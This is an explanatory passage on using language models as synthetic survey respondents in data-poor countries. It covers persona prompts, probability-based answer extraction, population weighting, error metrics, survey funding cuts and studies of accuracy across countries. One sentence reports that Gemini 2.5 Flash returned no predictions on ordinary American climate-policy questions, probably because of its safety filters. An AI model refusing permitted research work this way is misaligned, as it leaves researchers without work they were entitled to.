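# Synthetic survey respondents for data-poor countries and their use in setting and auditing norms for AI models

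## What are synthetic respondents, and why use them where surveys are scarce?

A synthetic respondent is a language model instructed to answer a survey as a particular person or group would. The instructions, called the persona prompt, describe whom to simulate by country, age, sex, education and so on. A researcher who runs enough personas to represent a whole population has a simulated public, and can use it to estimate the response distribution (the share of the population that chooses each answer) without interviewing anybody.

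Much of the early work simulated American voters. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) attributes this partly to the country's large election surveys, which researchers could use to check the simulated answers. Researchers also had reason to want a substitute for surveys, because response rates were falling and costs were rising. But the method could be most useful in data-poor countries, which have no recent, reliable and open survey on the question at hand. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because nobody can check the simulated answers in those countries.

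Estimates of world opinion also matter to people who build AI models. Pluralistic alignment is work to make AI models reflect or serve people with different values. A collective specification is a set of rules for an AI model that people write with input from a public. Both are harder to do well if surveys cover only the publics that pollsters can easily reach.

### From a persona to a national figure

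In the World Values Survey, people in dozens of countries answer a common questionnaire. One question is "How important is family in your life?", with four options from "Very important" to "Not at all important". In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) put 160 questions of this sort to nine openly available models. Their procedure is typical enough to serve as an example.

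The prompt opens with the persona in the second person ("You are a female. Your age falls into the 18-24 range") and names the country. Three worked examples follow, unrelated to values, whose only purpose is to show that an answer is a single letter. Their correct answers are in random positions to avoid biasing the model towards one letter. The family question is next, with its options lettered A to D. Jian and colleagues tried five persona formats, and accuracy varied by less than 1.3%, so the exact wording matters little.

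The obvious way to read the answer is repeated sampling, in which the researcher gives the model the same prompt many times, with its randomness switched on, and counts the answers. Suppose a persona of a young woman in rural Chad yields 80 A's, 15 B's, 4 C's and one D in 100 runs. Those counts are the persona's response distribution. They have sampling noise, as a poll of 100 people would, so the 80% share for A has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

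First-token probabilities need only one run. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come first. If the prompt makes clear that the answer is one letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D give a distribution over the answers. If these are 0.60, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the other 0.20 is spread over tokens that are not answers. Dividing each of the four by their total, 0.80, gives 75%, 18.75%, 5% and 1.25%.

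Jian and colleagues chose this second method in large part because of scale. With 2,420 population groups and 160 questions, they had up to 387,200 prompts per model, and sampling 100 answers to each would have required up to nearly 39 million answers. Instead, they kept the valid letters among the 20 most likely tokens and used a capped estimate for any letter that did not appear. This method works only if the developer releases the probabilities. It also assumes that the first letter matches the answer the model would have given in a fuller reply. Jian and colleagues checked this and found the two methods highly consistent for their short multiple-choice format, but that may not hold for longer answers.

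A persona represents only one group, so the researcher gets a national figure by simulating many groups and weighting each group's answers by its share of the population. In the invented example below, the groups differ by age and by whether they live in town.

| Group | Share of adults | Simulated "Very important" |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, under 35 | 20% | 70% |
| Urban, 35 and over | 10% | 80% |
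| Rural, under 35 | 40% | 85% |
| Rural, 35 and over | 30% | 95% |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 84.5%. A plain average of the four groups would give 82.5%, because it gives townspeople too much weight. Suppose the population shares come from an old census and the towns have since grown from 30% to 50% of all adults, with the age mix in town and country unchanged. The correct weights would then give 81.3%, so the original estimate would be about three points too high even if the language model's answers were accurate for every group. Synthetic respondents therefore still require up-to-date population data, which a country without surveys may also lack.

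Jian and colleagues stop before this step. Each of their groups combines a country with two of four attributes (sex, age, education, income) and contains more than ten real respondents. They score the simulation group by group and average the scores within each country. This average measures how well a model imitates sections of a population. That is related to how accurately it estimates the national percentage, but the two can differ because errors in different groups can cancel or add up.

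Researchers can also ask a model for a national estimate directly, without personas. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate, as a single percentage for each of 125 countries, how willing people there believe others are to contribute money to address climate change. This method is quicker and needs no weights, but it gives no breakdown by age or region unless the researcher asks for one. It also produces no individual answers, so researchers can't examine how answers vary within a country.

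### How to measure the error

Where a real survey exists, researchers can compare the simulated answers with it. The simplest measure is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between simulated and surveyed figures, usually in percentage points. If surveys put support for a policy at 60%, 40% and 75% in three countries and the simulation gives 55%, 47% and 72%, the gaps are 5, 7 and 3 points and the mean absolute error is 5 points. This measure ignores whether the simulated figures are too high or too low. A model that overstates support by 5 points everywhere scores the same as one that is off by 5 points in a random direction in each country, even though only the second model's errors would mostly cancel out in a world total.

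Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole response distributions. Call the surveyed distribution P, the simulated one Q, and their midpoint M. The divergence is the average of two quantities, the distance from P to M and the distance from Q to M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

A divergence of zero means that the two distributions are identical, and with logarithms to base 2 the maximum is 1. If people split 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and the synthetic respondents split 90–10, the midpoint is 70–30. The two distributions are at distances of 0.126 and 0.168 from the midpoint, and the divergence is the average of these, about 0.15. Jian and colleagues subtract the divergence from 1 and call the result accuracy; their nine models averaged between 0.538 and 0.739 across countries. Such scores are hard to compare between papers because some software returns the square root of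 the divergence (0.38 in the example) under nearly the same name. The measure also does not account for the order of the options. If a tenth of the population moves from "Very important" to "Rather important", the divergence is the same as if they move to "Not at all important", provided both options were empty before.

Simulated survey answers can have the right average but the wrong spread. The dispersion ratio measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the spread is right. Suppose five people rate their lives at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of ten, and five synthetic respondents give 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Both averages are 5, but the standard deviations are 2.83 and 0.63, which gives a ratio of 0.22. None of the synthetic ratings is very low or very high. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*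 (2026) reports a narrowing of this kind, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how many people in a country are badly off.

### Why the surveys are missing

A country that has surveys can still be data-poor if they are old. The latest World Values Survey wave that Jian and colleagues used, the seventh, ran from 2017 to 2022, so some of its answers are now nine years old. This is the mildest kind of scarcity, because researchers can still use an old wave to build a simulation and test its results.

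A missing sampling frame is a worse problem, because without a current one, more interviews do not make a sample representative. The frame is the list of households or districts from which a survey draws its sample, and it is usually based on a census. Language is another obstacle, since a questionnaire has to exist in the languages people speak at home. Jian and colleagues could test prompts in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish because the World Values Survey publishes its questionnaire in those languages. For a language with no questionnaire, someone would first have to write and check a translation, and the model would need to have been trained on enough text in that language to use the translation.

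Conflict keeps interviewers out and displaces people, which makes census data outdated. Some governments also forbid questions on certain topics, and on others people think it safer to lie. Simulation may sometimes get around censorship, but people who cannot answer a pollster freely often cannot write freely online either, so the model's training text has the same gap. Models also have their own restrictions. When Powdthavee and Geiger asked about American climate policies, a topic pollsters could freely survey, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned no predictions, probably because of its safety filters.

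The big opinion surveys miss many countries. Jian and colleagues found 59 countries that share enough World Values Survey questions to compare. In sub-Saharan Africa, the survey's seventh wave covered only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Regional barometers, networks of pollsters that each cover one part of the world, fill some of the gap. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, Afrobarometer has run ten rounds of surveys in up to 45 countries since 1999, with an eleventh under way in 2026 and 2027. Round 10 covered 38 countries, including Chad, Comoros and Guinea-Bissau for the first time. According to Afrobarometer (2026), staff prepared desk reports before Round 11 on whether surveys would be feasible in the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than 100 million inhabitants.

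Cost explains much of the scarcity of surveys. According to Afrobarometer's *AB25 the first quarter century of giving voice to African citizens*, a sound national poll involves interviewing 1,200 to 2,400 randomly selected people face to face, in the language each prefers, for a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points. Afrobarometer's Round 10 took 50,961 such interviews, according to Daily Guide Network's *Economic Hardship Persists For Most Africans*.

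Phone surveys are cheaper than in-person ones, though estimates of the saving vary widely. Collins, Glazerman and Wuyts (2025), in *Survey Mode Effects on Financial and Livelihood Outcomes*, put the cost of a completed in-person interview in Uganda at about three times that of a phone interview. Innovations for Poverty Action's *What Do We Really Know about Phone Surveying* cites one study in which in-person interviews cost 161% of the phone price, after adjusting for questionnaire length, and other estimates in which they cost over ten times as much per household as a remote survey. *Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys*, by Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues, observes that phone surveys have become a permanent part of data collection in many poorer countries since the pandemic. But they miss people without phones, and the people they reach may answer differently than they would in person.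 Markhof, Wollburg and colleagues, in *The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality*, isolated the effect of the phone itself in an experiment in rural Nigeria and found consistent differences from in-person answers across 20 measures of topics such as health, work and food security.

The best-known casualty of the 2025 aid cuts was the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) programme, which the United States had funded for four decades. Its surveys typically sample 5,000 to 30,000 households and ask mainly about births, deaths, nutrition, disease and schooling, so they are no substitute for opinion polls. But in some countries the DHS is the only nationally representative survey, so a simulation that weights its personas by age, schooling and region may have no other source for the weights.

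The US government ended its support for the Demographic and Health Surveys in February 2025. It cancelled a five-year contract worth $236.8 million, or about $47 million a year (Jerving 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* counted 23 countries with surveys in preparation or in the field, ten of which had finished collecting data and were waiting for analysis. The survey archive also closed to new users, but it has since reopened (King, *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*).

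The programme has survived in a smaller form. The Gates Foundation committed $39 million for three years in July 2025, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. The Gates grant ends in 2028. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027. The US State Department has also invited bids for up to $80 million of work on population surveys over five years. Mather's *New State Department Funding Opportunity on Population-Based Surveys and Surveillance* (2026) notes that the call builds on the DHS and encourages the use of AI in data collection, but omits reproductive health and family planning from its priorities. According to KFF's *The Advancing Global Health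 Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism*, the department had announced no awards at the latest count.

The cuts went well beyond one programme. In 2025, the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys sent a questionnaire to the statistical offices of 130 low- and middle-income countries. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025) reports that 45 of the 65 offices to which the questions applied had lost funding since January, including all 11 in low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which offices had cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten. Only about half of the offices replied, and the task force warns against treating them as representative. The direction of any bias is unclear. Two of the offices that replied said domestic instability kept them from answering the questions,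 and a fair number of those that didn't reply may be no better off.

### The case for simulating anyway

Querying a language model costs far less than this. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), which compares 179 countries, reports a cost of $2.20 for running one of its prompts on Mistral-Large-3, a 675-billion-parameter model. That study did not simulate survey respondents, and a full set of personas would need far more queries. But even a thousand times that cost would be $2,200, which is too little to field a national survey.

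Researchers can also adapt synthetic respondents to new questions faster than they can adapt surveys. The DHS programme takes five years to revise its core questionnaire, with consultation around the world, and has put the current revision on hold for lack of resources. A researcher can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. This speed matters most for questions that no pollster has yet asked, which include nearly everything one might want to know about how an AI model should behave in Guinea-Bissau. A synthetic respondent will at least produce an answer to such questions, for any country.

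The answers are sometimes quite good. Given only the name of a country, the best model in Powdthavee and Geiger's study (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model) had a mean absolute error of 7.56 points. That would be poor for a poll, but it is rather impressive for a method that involves no interviews. Adding economic and demographic indicators helped little, but adding one surveyed fact, the share of people who were themselves willing to contribute, reduced the error to 5.35 points. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) found that GPT-4 respondents resembled real ones reasonably well on average in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though the correlations tended to be weaker than in the United States.

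The 7.56 warrants some caution because Gallup had surveyed every country in the test, and developers trained some of the models after the results came out. Powdthavee and Geiger tried to rule out memorisation by swapping the names of countries, which barely changed the error. But the prompts in that test also contained the surveyed facts about each country. A model given only a country's name can rely only on what it learned in training, and it will have learned less about a country that no one has surveyed.

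Some practitioners in the countries concerned are much less impressed. GeoPoll, a firm that runs phone surveys in Africa, Asia and Latin America, built synthetic twins of more than 1,000 Kenyan interviewees, matched on age, sex, schooling and location. It reports that the twins' answers were "almost always wrong", even on unemployment and household make-up. This claim deserves some caution because GeoPoll sells interviews and has published few figures to support it. The firm concludes that "We cannot model what we've never measured", though it does use synthetic respondents to test questionnaires before fieldwork.

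A defender of simulation can grant most of this and still argue that the realistic alternative to a simulated Eritrea is usually a table of world opinion with no row for Eritrea, and seldom a good survey of the country. Anyone who publishes a world average from that table assumes either that Eritreans think much like the average of the people surveyed or that there are too few Eritreans to matter. An explicit estimate with an honest margin of error would be better. It is harder to say whether anyone can supply that margin, because accuracy tends to be lower in poorer and less connected countries, and $2.20 doesn't pay for a way to measure how much lower in a country with no survey to check against.

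## How much does accuracy fall in poorer and less connected countries?

Among countries with surveys to check against, accuracy tends to fall as incomes and internet use fall. The decline is moderate, and in several tests accuracy varied more with the choice of model or question than with the country. It is unclear how much of the decline comes from a shortage of online text about poor countries, the usual explanation, and how much from other conditions associated with poverty.

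### One figure for each of 125 countries

The test by Powdthavee and Geiger covers the most countries. Their benchmark is a Gallup survey of 129,902 people from 2021 and 2022, with about 1,000 respondents in a typical country. Gallup asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then what share of people in their country they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people guessed that only 43% were. The models had to predict the average guess in each country, and their accuracy may be higher or lower for people's own opinions.

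Powdthavee and Geiger gave the models eight levels of information. The lowest level was only the country's name. The others added various combinations of the population's age, education and religiosity, economic indicators, the average temperature, and the share of people who were themselves willing to give 1% of their income. The fullest prompt for Argentina contained ten such facts, including the respondents' average age (42.1) and the share willing to give (62.2%). The table shows the mean absolute error, in percentage points, at three of the eight levels.

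| Model | Country name only | Name and people's own willingness | All information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.56 | 5.35 | 4.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.12 | 5.35 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.99 | 13.82 | 13.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.89 | 14.77 |

The last column shows the average error over ten random test sets, each containing a fifth of the countries. Powdthavee and Geiger used these sets to compare the models with statistical methods fitted to the other four fifths. Ordinary regression had an error of 4.79 points, and Lasso, a form of regression that discards weak predictors, had 4.66. Claude's error was about the same, at 4.60, which is respectable because the regressions were fitted to data from about 95 surveyed countries and Claude was given no worked examples.

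However, only the first column is available in a data-poor country. People's own willingness to pay comes from the same survey as the figure the models had to predict, and a pollster who asks one question could add the other for very little money. The 4.60 therefore applies to a country where an existing survey lacks only one question. For a country with no survey, the relevant figure is 7.56, or 13.0 if the researcher chose Gemini.

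GPT and Gemini became less accurate when they received the survey figure. Their predictions followed it too closely (with a standardised coefficient of about 0.95 for both, against 0.79 in the real data) and put people's guesses too near people's actual willingness. The real gap between guesses and willingness averaged 28.7 points across countries, but Gemini's predictions implied a gap of 14.2 points and GPT's a gap of 15.4. These shortfalls of 14.5 and 13.3 points are almost as large as the models' total errors, so nearly all of the error came from underestimating, in nearly every country, how pessimistic people are about each other.

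All four models were more accurate in countries with more internet users and higher GDP per person. Depending on the model, internet use accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries, and GDP per person for 11% to 27%. Both figures were highest for Gemini, the least accurate model.

Suppose two of the 125 countries are picked at random. If GDP and error both followed a bell curve, these R² figures would mean that the error is smaller in the richer country about 61% of the time for the model whose errors depend least on GDP, and about 67% of the time for Gemini. Chance would give 50%, so the models still predict many poor countries better than rich ones.

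### Accuracy over many questions

A single climate question might be unrepresentative. Jian and colleagues had 160 questions on values, and their main interest was how evenly a model's accuracy is spread over 59 countries. They measure this with an equality index, which is the standard deviation of the country accuracies divided by their mean:

Eq = σ / μ

If a model scored 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 in three countries, the mean would be 0.70, the standard deviation 0.08, and the index about 0.12. A lower value means the model's accuracy varies less between countries, and zero means it is equally accurate everywhere. The nine models in the study had values between 0.029 and 0.055. The table shows five of these models, with the accuracy in each model's best and worst country calculated from the reported difference and ratio between the two.

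| Model | Average accuracy | Equality index | Worst country | Best country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.049 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.029 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.045 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.053 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Accuracy varies more between models than between countries. GLM-4-9B was more accurate in its worst country than Qwen2.5-3B was in its best. For a researcher simulating Iraqis, choosing a good model would improve accuracy by more than the average model's gap between Iraq and Australia.

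The table also shows a weakness of the index. ChatGLM3-6B has the most equal scores, but GLM-4-9B is more accurate in its worst country than ChatGLM3-6B is in its own. People in the worst-simulated countries would do better with GLM-4-9B, and for a data-poor country that minimum accuracy matters more than the spread of scores. Jian and colleagues recognize that a uniformly poor model can look fair, and they also report the geometric mean of a model's average divergence and its equality index. This composite does not remove the problem, because ChatGLM3-6B also scores best on it (0.096, against 0.113 for GLM-4-9B).

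A drop in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.66 is hard to interpret on its own, but it can be compared with the divergence between groups of real people, which Jian and colleagues computed from the same survey. Groups that differed only in sex had an average divergence of 0.21, those that differed only in education 0.29, and those that differed only in country 0.48. GLM-4-9B's simulations had a divergence from the real population of about 0.20 in its best country and 0.34 in its worst. Even in the worst case, the simulated answers were closer to the right country's answers than real answers from another country typically are. The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because some of the groups had barely more than ten respondents, and chance alone makes small groups diverge.

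Jian and colleagues correlated the models' accuracy for each country with national indicators, using Spearman correlations, which compare only the rank order of countries. For most models, accuracy rose significantly with GDP per person, internet use and a country's score on the Global Innovation Index. For almost all of them, it also rose with the World Bank's six measures of governance, which include the rule of law and control of corruption. Most models were less accurate for countries where people accept large differences in power, and accuracy tended to be higher for individualistic countries.

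The country ranking does not depend on any one topic. When Jian and colleagues dropped each of the 11 groups of questions in turn, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.94 or higher. The ranking of models by equality is less stable, correlating with the original at only 0.57 under a different weighting of the questions, so small differences in the index between models mean little. A second set of surveys, on the environment, health, gender and national identity, produced a similar spread of accuracy across 20 countries, though more than half were European and none was Latin American.

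All nine models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Scale alone may not make accuracy more even across countries. In the study, Llama-3-70B was no more accurate than the eight-billion-parameter version (0.623 against 0.628) and no more even. Qwen2.5-72B was more accurate than the seven-billion-parameter version but less even, because its gains went disproportionately to countries where the smaller model already did well, or at least not to those furthest behind. These results are weak evidence about models trained two years later on different data, but they are a reason not to assume that the gap between countries will close by itself.

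*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* tested seven somewhat newer models, the latest of them Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the Global Preference Survey, which measures willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfair treatment. Each model answered as each of roughly 70,000 real respondents, given that person's age, sex, region, country and self-rated cognitive skills. The study ran one model twice, once in local languages and once in English.

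The researchers then correlated real and simulated answers across individuals within each of 74 countries. The correlation was higher in richer countries, by 0.008 to 0.009 for each unit of the logarithm of GDP per person. If the logarithm is natural, a country ten times as rich as another would have a correlation only about 0.02 higher. This relationship is small but statistically very clear (p < 0.001). The simulations predicted individuals poorly everywhere, so accuracy had little room to fall in poorer countries. A one-unit difference in a simulated preference went with an average difference of 0.09 in the real one, and most of that disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, sex and cognitive skills.

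The same study suggests that such simulations are weakest at reproducing national differences. When the researchers split respondents by age, sex or cognitive skills, the simulated difference between the two halves agreed with the real one in 77% of cases. When they split countries by cultural measures, such as how individualistic they are, the figure was 50%. A persona prompt for a data-poor country depends heavily on the model reproducing these differences between societies.

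Trust was the least accurately simulated of the six preferences. Within countries, the simulated answers correlated positively with the real ones only about half the time, as random answers would. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a positive correlation in 85% of countries, but the newer GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one in only 22% and 24%. In most countries, GPT-4o tended to assign higher trust to less trusting people.

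### How well does it work in a well-surveyed country?

Results from the United States show how well the method works under good conditions, because the country is rich, well connected and probably the most heavily polled in the world. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Pew Research Center tried to reproduce three of its own surveys from the first half of 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than any in the cross-country tests.

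Pew Research Center used personas far more detailed than a country and an age band, building a synthetic twin for each of several thousand members of its panel. Each profile included the person's county, income, religious attendance, union membership, internet use and vote in the last two national elections, plus 71 other items from an earlier survey, many of them opinions. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote observations about each person from a social scientist's point of view. The twin then answered the questionnaire one question at a time, with access to its earlier answers, and in Spanish if its human counterpart had done so.

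After all this, the average error was 12.4 percentage points. It was 11.3 and 11.2 points in the two surveys that dealt mainly with domestic politics, and 14.7 in the one on international affairs, which also tested factual knowledge. The error was fairly similar for men and women and across age groups. It was larger for Black adults (15.1 points) than for White adults (12.5), and larger for people with no more than a high-school education (13.6) than for college graduates (11.9). It was largest for Republicans (16.1). Pew Research Center also lists people who rarely or never use the internet among the groups its twins simulated especially poorly.

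People building personas for Chad won't have 71 earlier answers from each person, so expecting an error below 12 points on comparable questions would be optimistic. GeoPoll, the phone-survey firm, reported much worse results from its Kenyan digital twins.

Pew's result shows the limits of one method, though. Powdthavee and Geiger's models, except Gemini, came within 8 or 9 points when given only a country's name. One reason is that they estimated a national percentage directly. Pew Research Center acknowledges that direct estimates are generally more accurate, but it used twins to see where the simulation went wrong for particular groups. Another difference is that Pew asked about many subjects, a lot of them in the news that month, whereas the climate study used one question with a fairly stable answer.

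Accuracy can vary greatly between questions, even with the same people and the same method. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe experiments with digital twins of Americans for the survey company Verasight, which has its own interest in the answer. The twins' results were within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, they differed by up to 12.8 points. Presidential approval may be easier to predict partly because it closely follows party, and partly because pollsters ask about it every week and the results are widely available online. In a data-poor country, almost every question is one that pollsters have not asked before.

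Powdthavee and Geiger also repeated their test on 24 questions about American climate policy, such as a carbon tax and the Green New Deal. Claude's average error rose from 4.60 points on the original question, which covered 125 countries, many of them poor, to 8.30 on the American questions, while Llama's fell from 7.00 to 3.71. A change of question within one rich country could raise or lower the error by more than three points, depending on the model.

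### Are the poorest countries simulated worst?

Simulation is less accurate, on average, for poor and poorly connected countries. This was true in three tests that used different questions, models and measures of error, which is good evidence for a general tendency. It doesn't show that accuracy is lowest in the poorest countries. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one researchers sometimes make, that simulation works worst exactly where surveys are scarcest, which would make it a rather useless substitute for them.

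Errors do not appear to follow national income. Claude's errors on the climate question were lowest in Europe and highest in Asia. Llama's were lowest in Europe and Africa and highest in South America, which is much richer than Africa. Jian and colleagues found that the models did best in Australia, North America and Europe, and they single out Egypt, Jordan and Iraq for low accuracy. All three are richer than Ethiopia, which was also in the sample. GLM-4-9B's answers for Iraq were often closer to American opinion than to Iraqi opinion, an error that could occur for a country at any income level.

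Income and internet access don't fully explain how accurately a model simulates a country's people. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are rich, and nearly everyone there is online. Yet *Beyond WEIRD*, which asked about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment, found that GPT-4's answers tended to match those of real respondents less closely there than in the United States. Other possible factors are language and distance from the American views that dominate the training text. In all three countries, the synthetic respondents were more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones, but this bias was smaller in the two Gulf countries than in the United States.

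In the simulated Global Preference Survey, the correlation between real and simulated answers rose with GDP per person and with an index of digital development, but neither population nor the number of internet users made a reliable difference to it. The usual explanation for the gradient is that people in poor countries write less online, so models have less to learn from. If the total amount of text were all that mattered, simulations should also be accurate for poor countries with many internet users. The number of users is a crude measure of text, since a million people who mainly watch videos write little, but the result is still some evidence that the amount of text is not the full explanation.

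By contrast, Pew's finding about Americans who are rarely online is the best evidence that being offline matters in itself. These people live in the same country as everyone else in the study and answered the same pollster's questions, so national wealth and survey quality cannot explain why their twins did worse. Age alone cannot explain it either, since the error for people over 65 was only 12.8 points. But Americans who are rarely online may well have less schooling and lower incomes than other Americans, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being offline from the effects of education and income.

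Survey quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. Accuracy here means agreement with a survey, so a model that describes people's views correctly will seem inaccurate if the survey is wrong. For example, if people in an authoritarian country told interviewers that they trusted the police when they didn't, synthetic respondents who expressed distrust would be counted as wrong. Models would then seem less accurate under bad governments even if they described people's real views equally well everywhere, and this could produce a correlation between accuracy and governance much like the one Jian and colleagues found. Weak governance and low income often go together, so the same problem could produce part of the correlation with GDP.

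Small samples have a similar effect. Jian and colleagues compared models with groups of as few as eleven people, where each person accounts for nine percentage points. Even a perfect simulation would miss such a group's answers by a fair margin. The survey reached about 1,200 people each in Iraq, Egypt and Jordan, compared with 2,596 in the United States and 4,018 in Canada, so the groups in the first three countries were probably smaller, which alone would make the measured errors larger. Sample size cannot be the main explanation, because New Zealand had only 1,053 respondents and Indonesia had 3,200, but it could account for part of the gap, which was not very wide.

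Some populations may also be harder to predict because their opinions are unusual. This matters for Gemini, whose errors had the strongest relationship with GDP. Gemini predicted a gap of roughly 14 points between people's willingness to pay and their guesses about others, and its estimates barely followed the real gap across countries (r = 0.15). Its error was therefore largest where people underestimated each other most. The real gap was 44 points in Guinea and 42 in Afghanistan, but 13 in France. If people in poor countries tend to be more pessimistic about their compatriots, a model's errors could be larger in those countries even if its training data contained as much about Guinea as about France.

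Jian and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how much a country's people disagree among themselves and how accurately models simulate them. The median correlation across the nine models was 0.13, and it was negative for some models and positive for others. They therefore largely dismissed the possibility that accuracy is lower in poor countries because people there are more divided and so harder to simulate.

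Data from 59 or even 125 countries can't separate the effects of income, connectivity, governance, language and survey quality, because they rise and fall together. Someone who only wants to know how far to trust a simulation of a poor country may not care which of them is responsible, but the cause matters more for a country that has never had a survey. If low-quality surveys explain much of the gradient, the models may be more accurate in such places than the figures suggest, but this wouldn't follow if the cause were a shortage of text.

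There is reason to think that accuracy falls further in unsurveyed countries than has been measured elsewhere. No model can have been trained on polls from a country that has none, and comparisons among surveyed countries can't measure how much this reduces accuracy.

The other reason is that difficult cases tend to drop out of the tests. The virtual Global Preference Survey left out Morocco because its translation software did not support Moroccan Arabic, and Cambodia because too many of the answers in a pilot were unusable. In other countries, it simulated only people who had taken the original survey in the country's most common survey language. For comparisons between models, it kept only those for whom every model had returned an answer. The resulting data set covers more than 99% of the original respondents in the United States and Japan, but only 32% in South Africa and 29% in Rwanda.

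## What do the simulated answers get wrong?

An accuracy score measures how far simulated answers are from real ones, but it doesn't show how they differ. Simulated Iraqis might answer too much like Americans. They might all answer like a stereotypical Iraqi, whatever their age or schooling, or agree with one another far more than real Iraqis do. Researchers have found all of these errors, and fixing one can make another worse.

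### Drift toward better-documented countries

The World Values Survey asks people how much they trust their family. Over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans answer "Trust completely". When Jian and colleagues simulated respondents from both countries with GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of their nine models, about 40% in each country gave that answer. That was about 20 points too low for Americans and more than 55 too low for Iraqis, and naming Iraq in the persona prompt made hardly any difference.

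Jian and colleagues also checked how often the simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis. For each question, they compared the simulated answers' divergence from real Iraqi answers with their divergence from real American answers. The simulated Iraqis were closer to the Americans on more than half of the questions, and the tendency was clearest where the two countries differ a lot. This doesn't prove that the model was copying Americans. A model that gave 40% for every country would also count as closer to the United States on the family question, because 40% is nearer to the real American figure of 60% than to the Iraqi figure of 95%.

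In their Jordanian example, 70% of Americans choose freedom when they have to choose between freedom and security, while 90% of Jordanians choose security. Qwen2.5-72B put 100% on freedom with an English prompt that named Jordan, but 79.2% on security with an Arabic prompt. The model had evidently learned something relevant to Jordan that the English prompt did not bring out.

Jian and colleagues suggest that the drift begins with the training text, in which some countries appear far more often than others. A language model learns from this text to predict the next word. If the text contains little about how Iraqis see their families, the model predicts whatever usually follows a question about family, and the word "Iraq" changes the prediction only slightly. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it against the training data.

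Newer models have a similar problem. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The participants, mostly students, had judged 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations. The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did.

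When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These default answers were less close to what Americans had actually told the survey, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) instead reports that models answering as a "typical person" give answers that fall among the values of Catholic Europe, and that naming a country moves the answers only part of the way towards that country's values.

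The models understated the differences between societies, but doubling those differences would often push a society's estimate further in the wrong direction. Correlations across societies between the estimates and the real ratings, calculated for each scenario, averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about how countries differ on these. None reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic, although people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. This makes the Jordanian result less encouraging, since an Arabic prompt may produce an answer typical of Arabic speakers in general.

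### Answering for the country instead of the person

Simulated answers can also roughly match the differences between countries while reflecting almost nothing else in the persona prompt. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) tested this on the European Social Survey. Wang drew 685 respondents from each of 30 countries, the number available in the smallest national sample, and had two small open models answer 42 questions as each respondent. The most detailed personas used 20 variables, including education, income, political orientation and trade union membership.

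For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated national averages with the 30 real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated averages vary across countries exactly in step with the real ones. The table shows the median correlation across the 42 questions for Qwen 2.5-7B, the better of the two models.

| What the persona contained | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
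| Sex, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |

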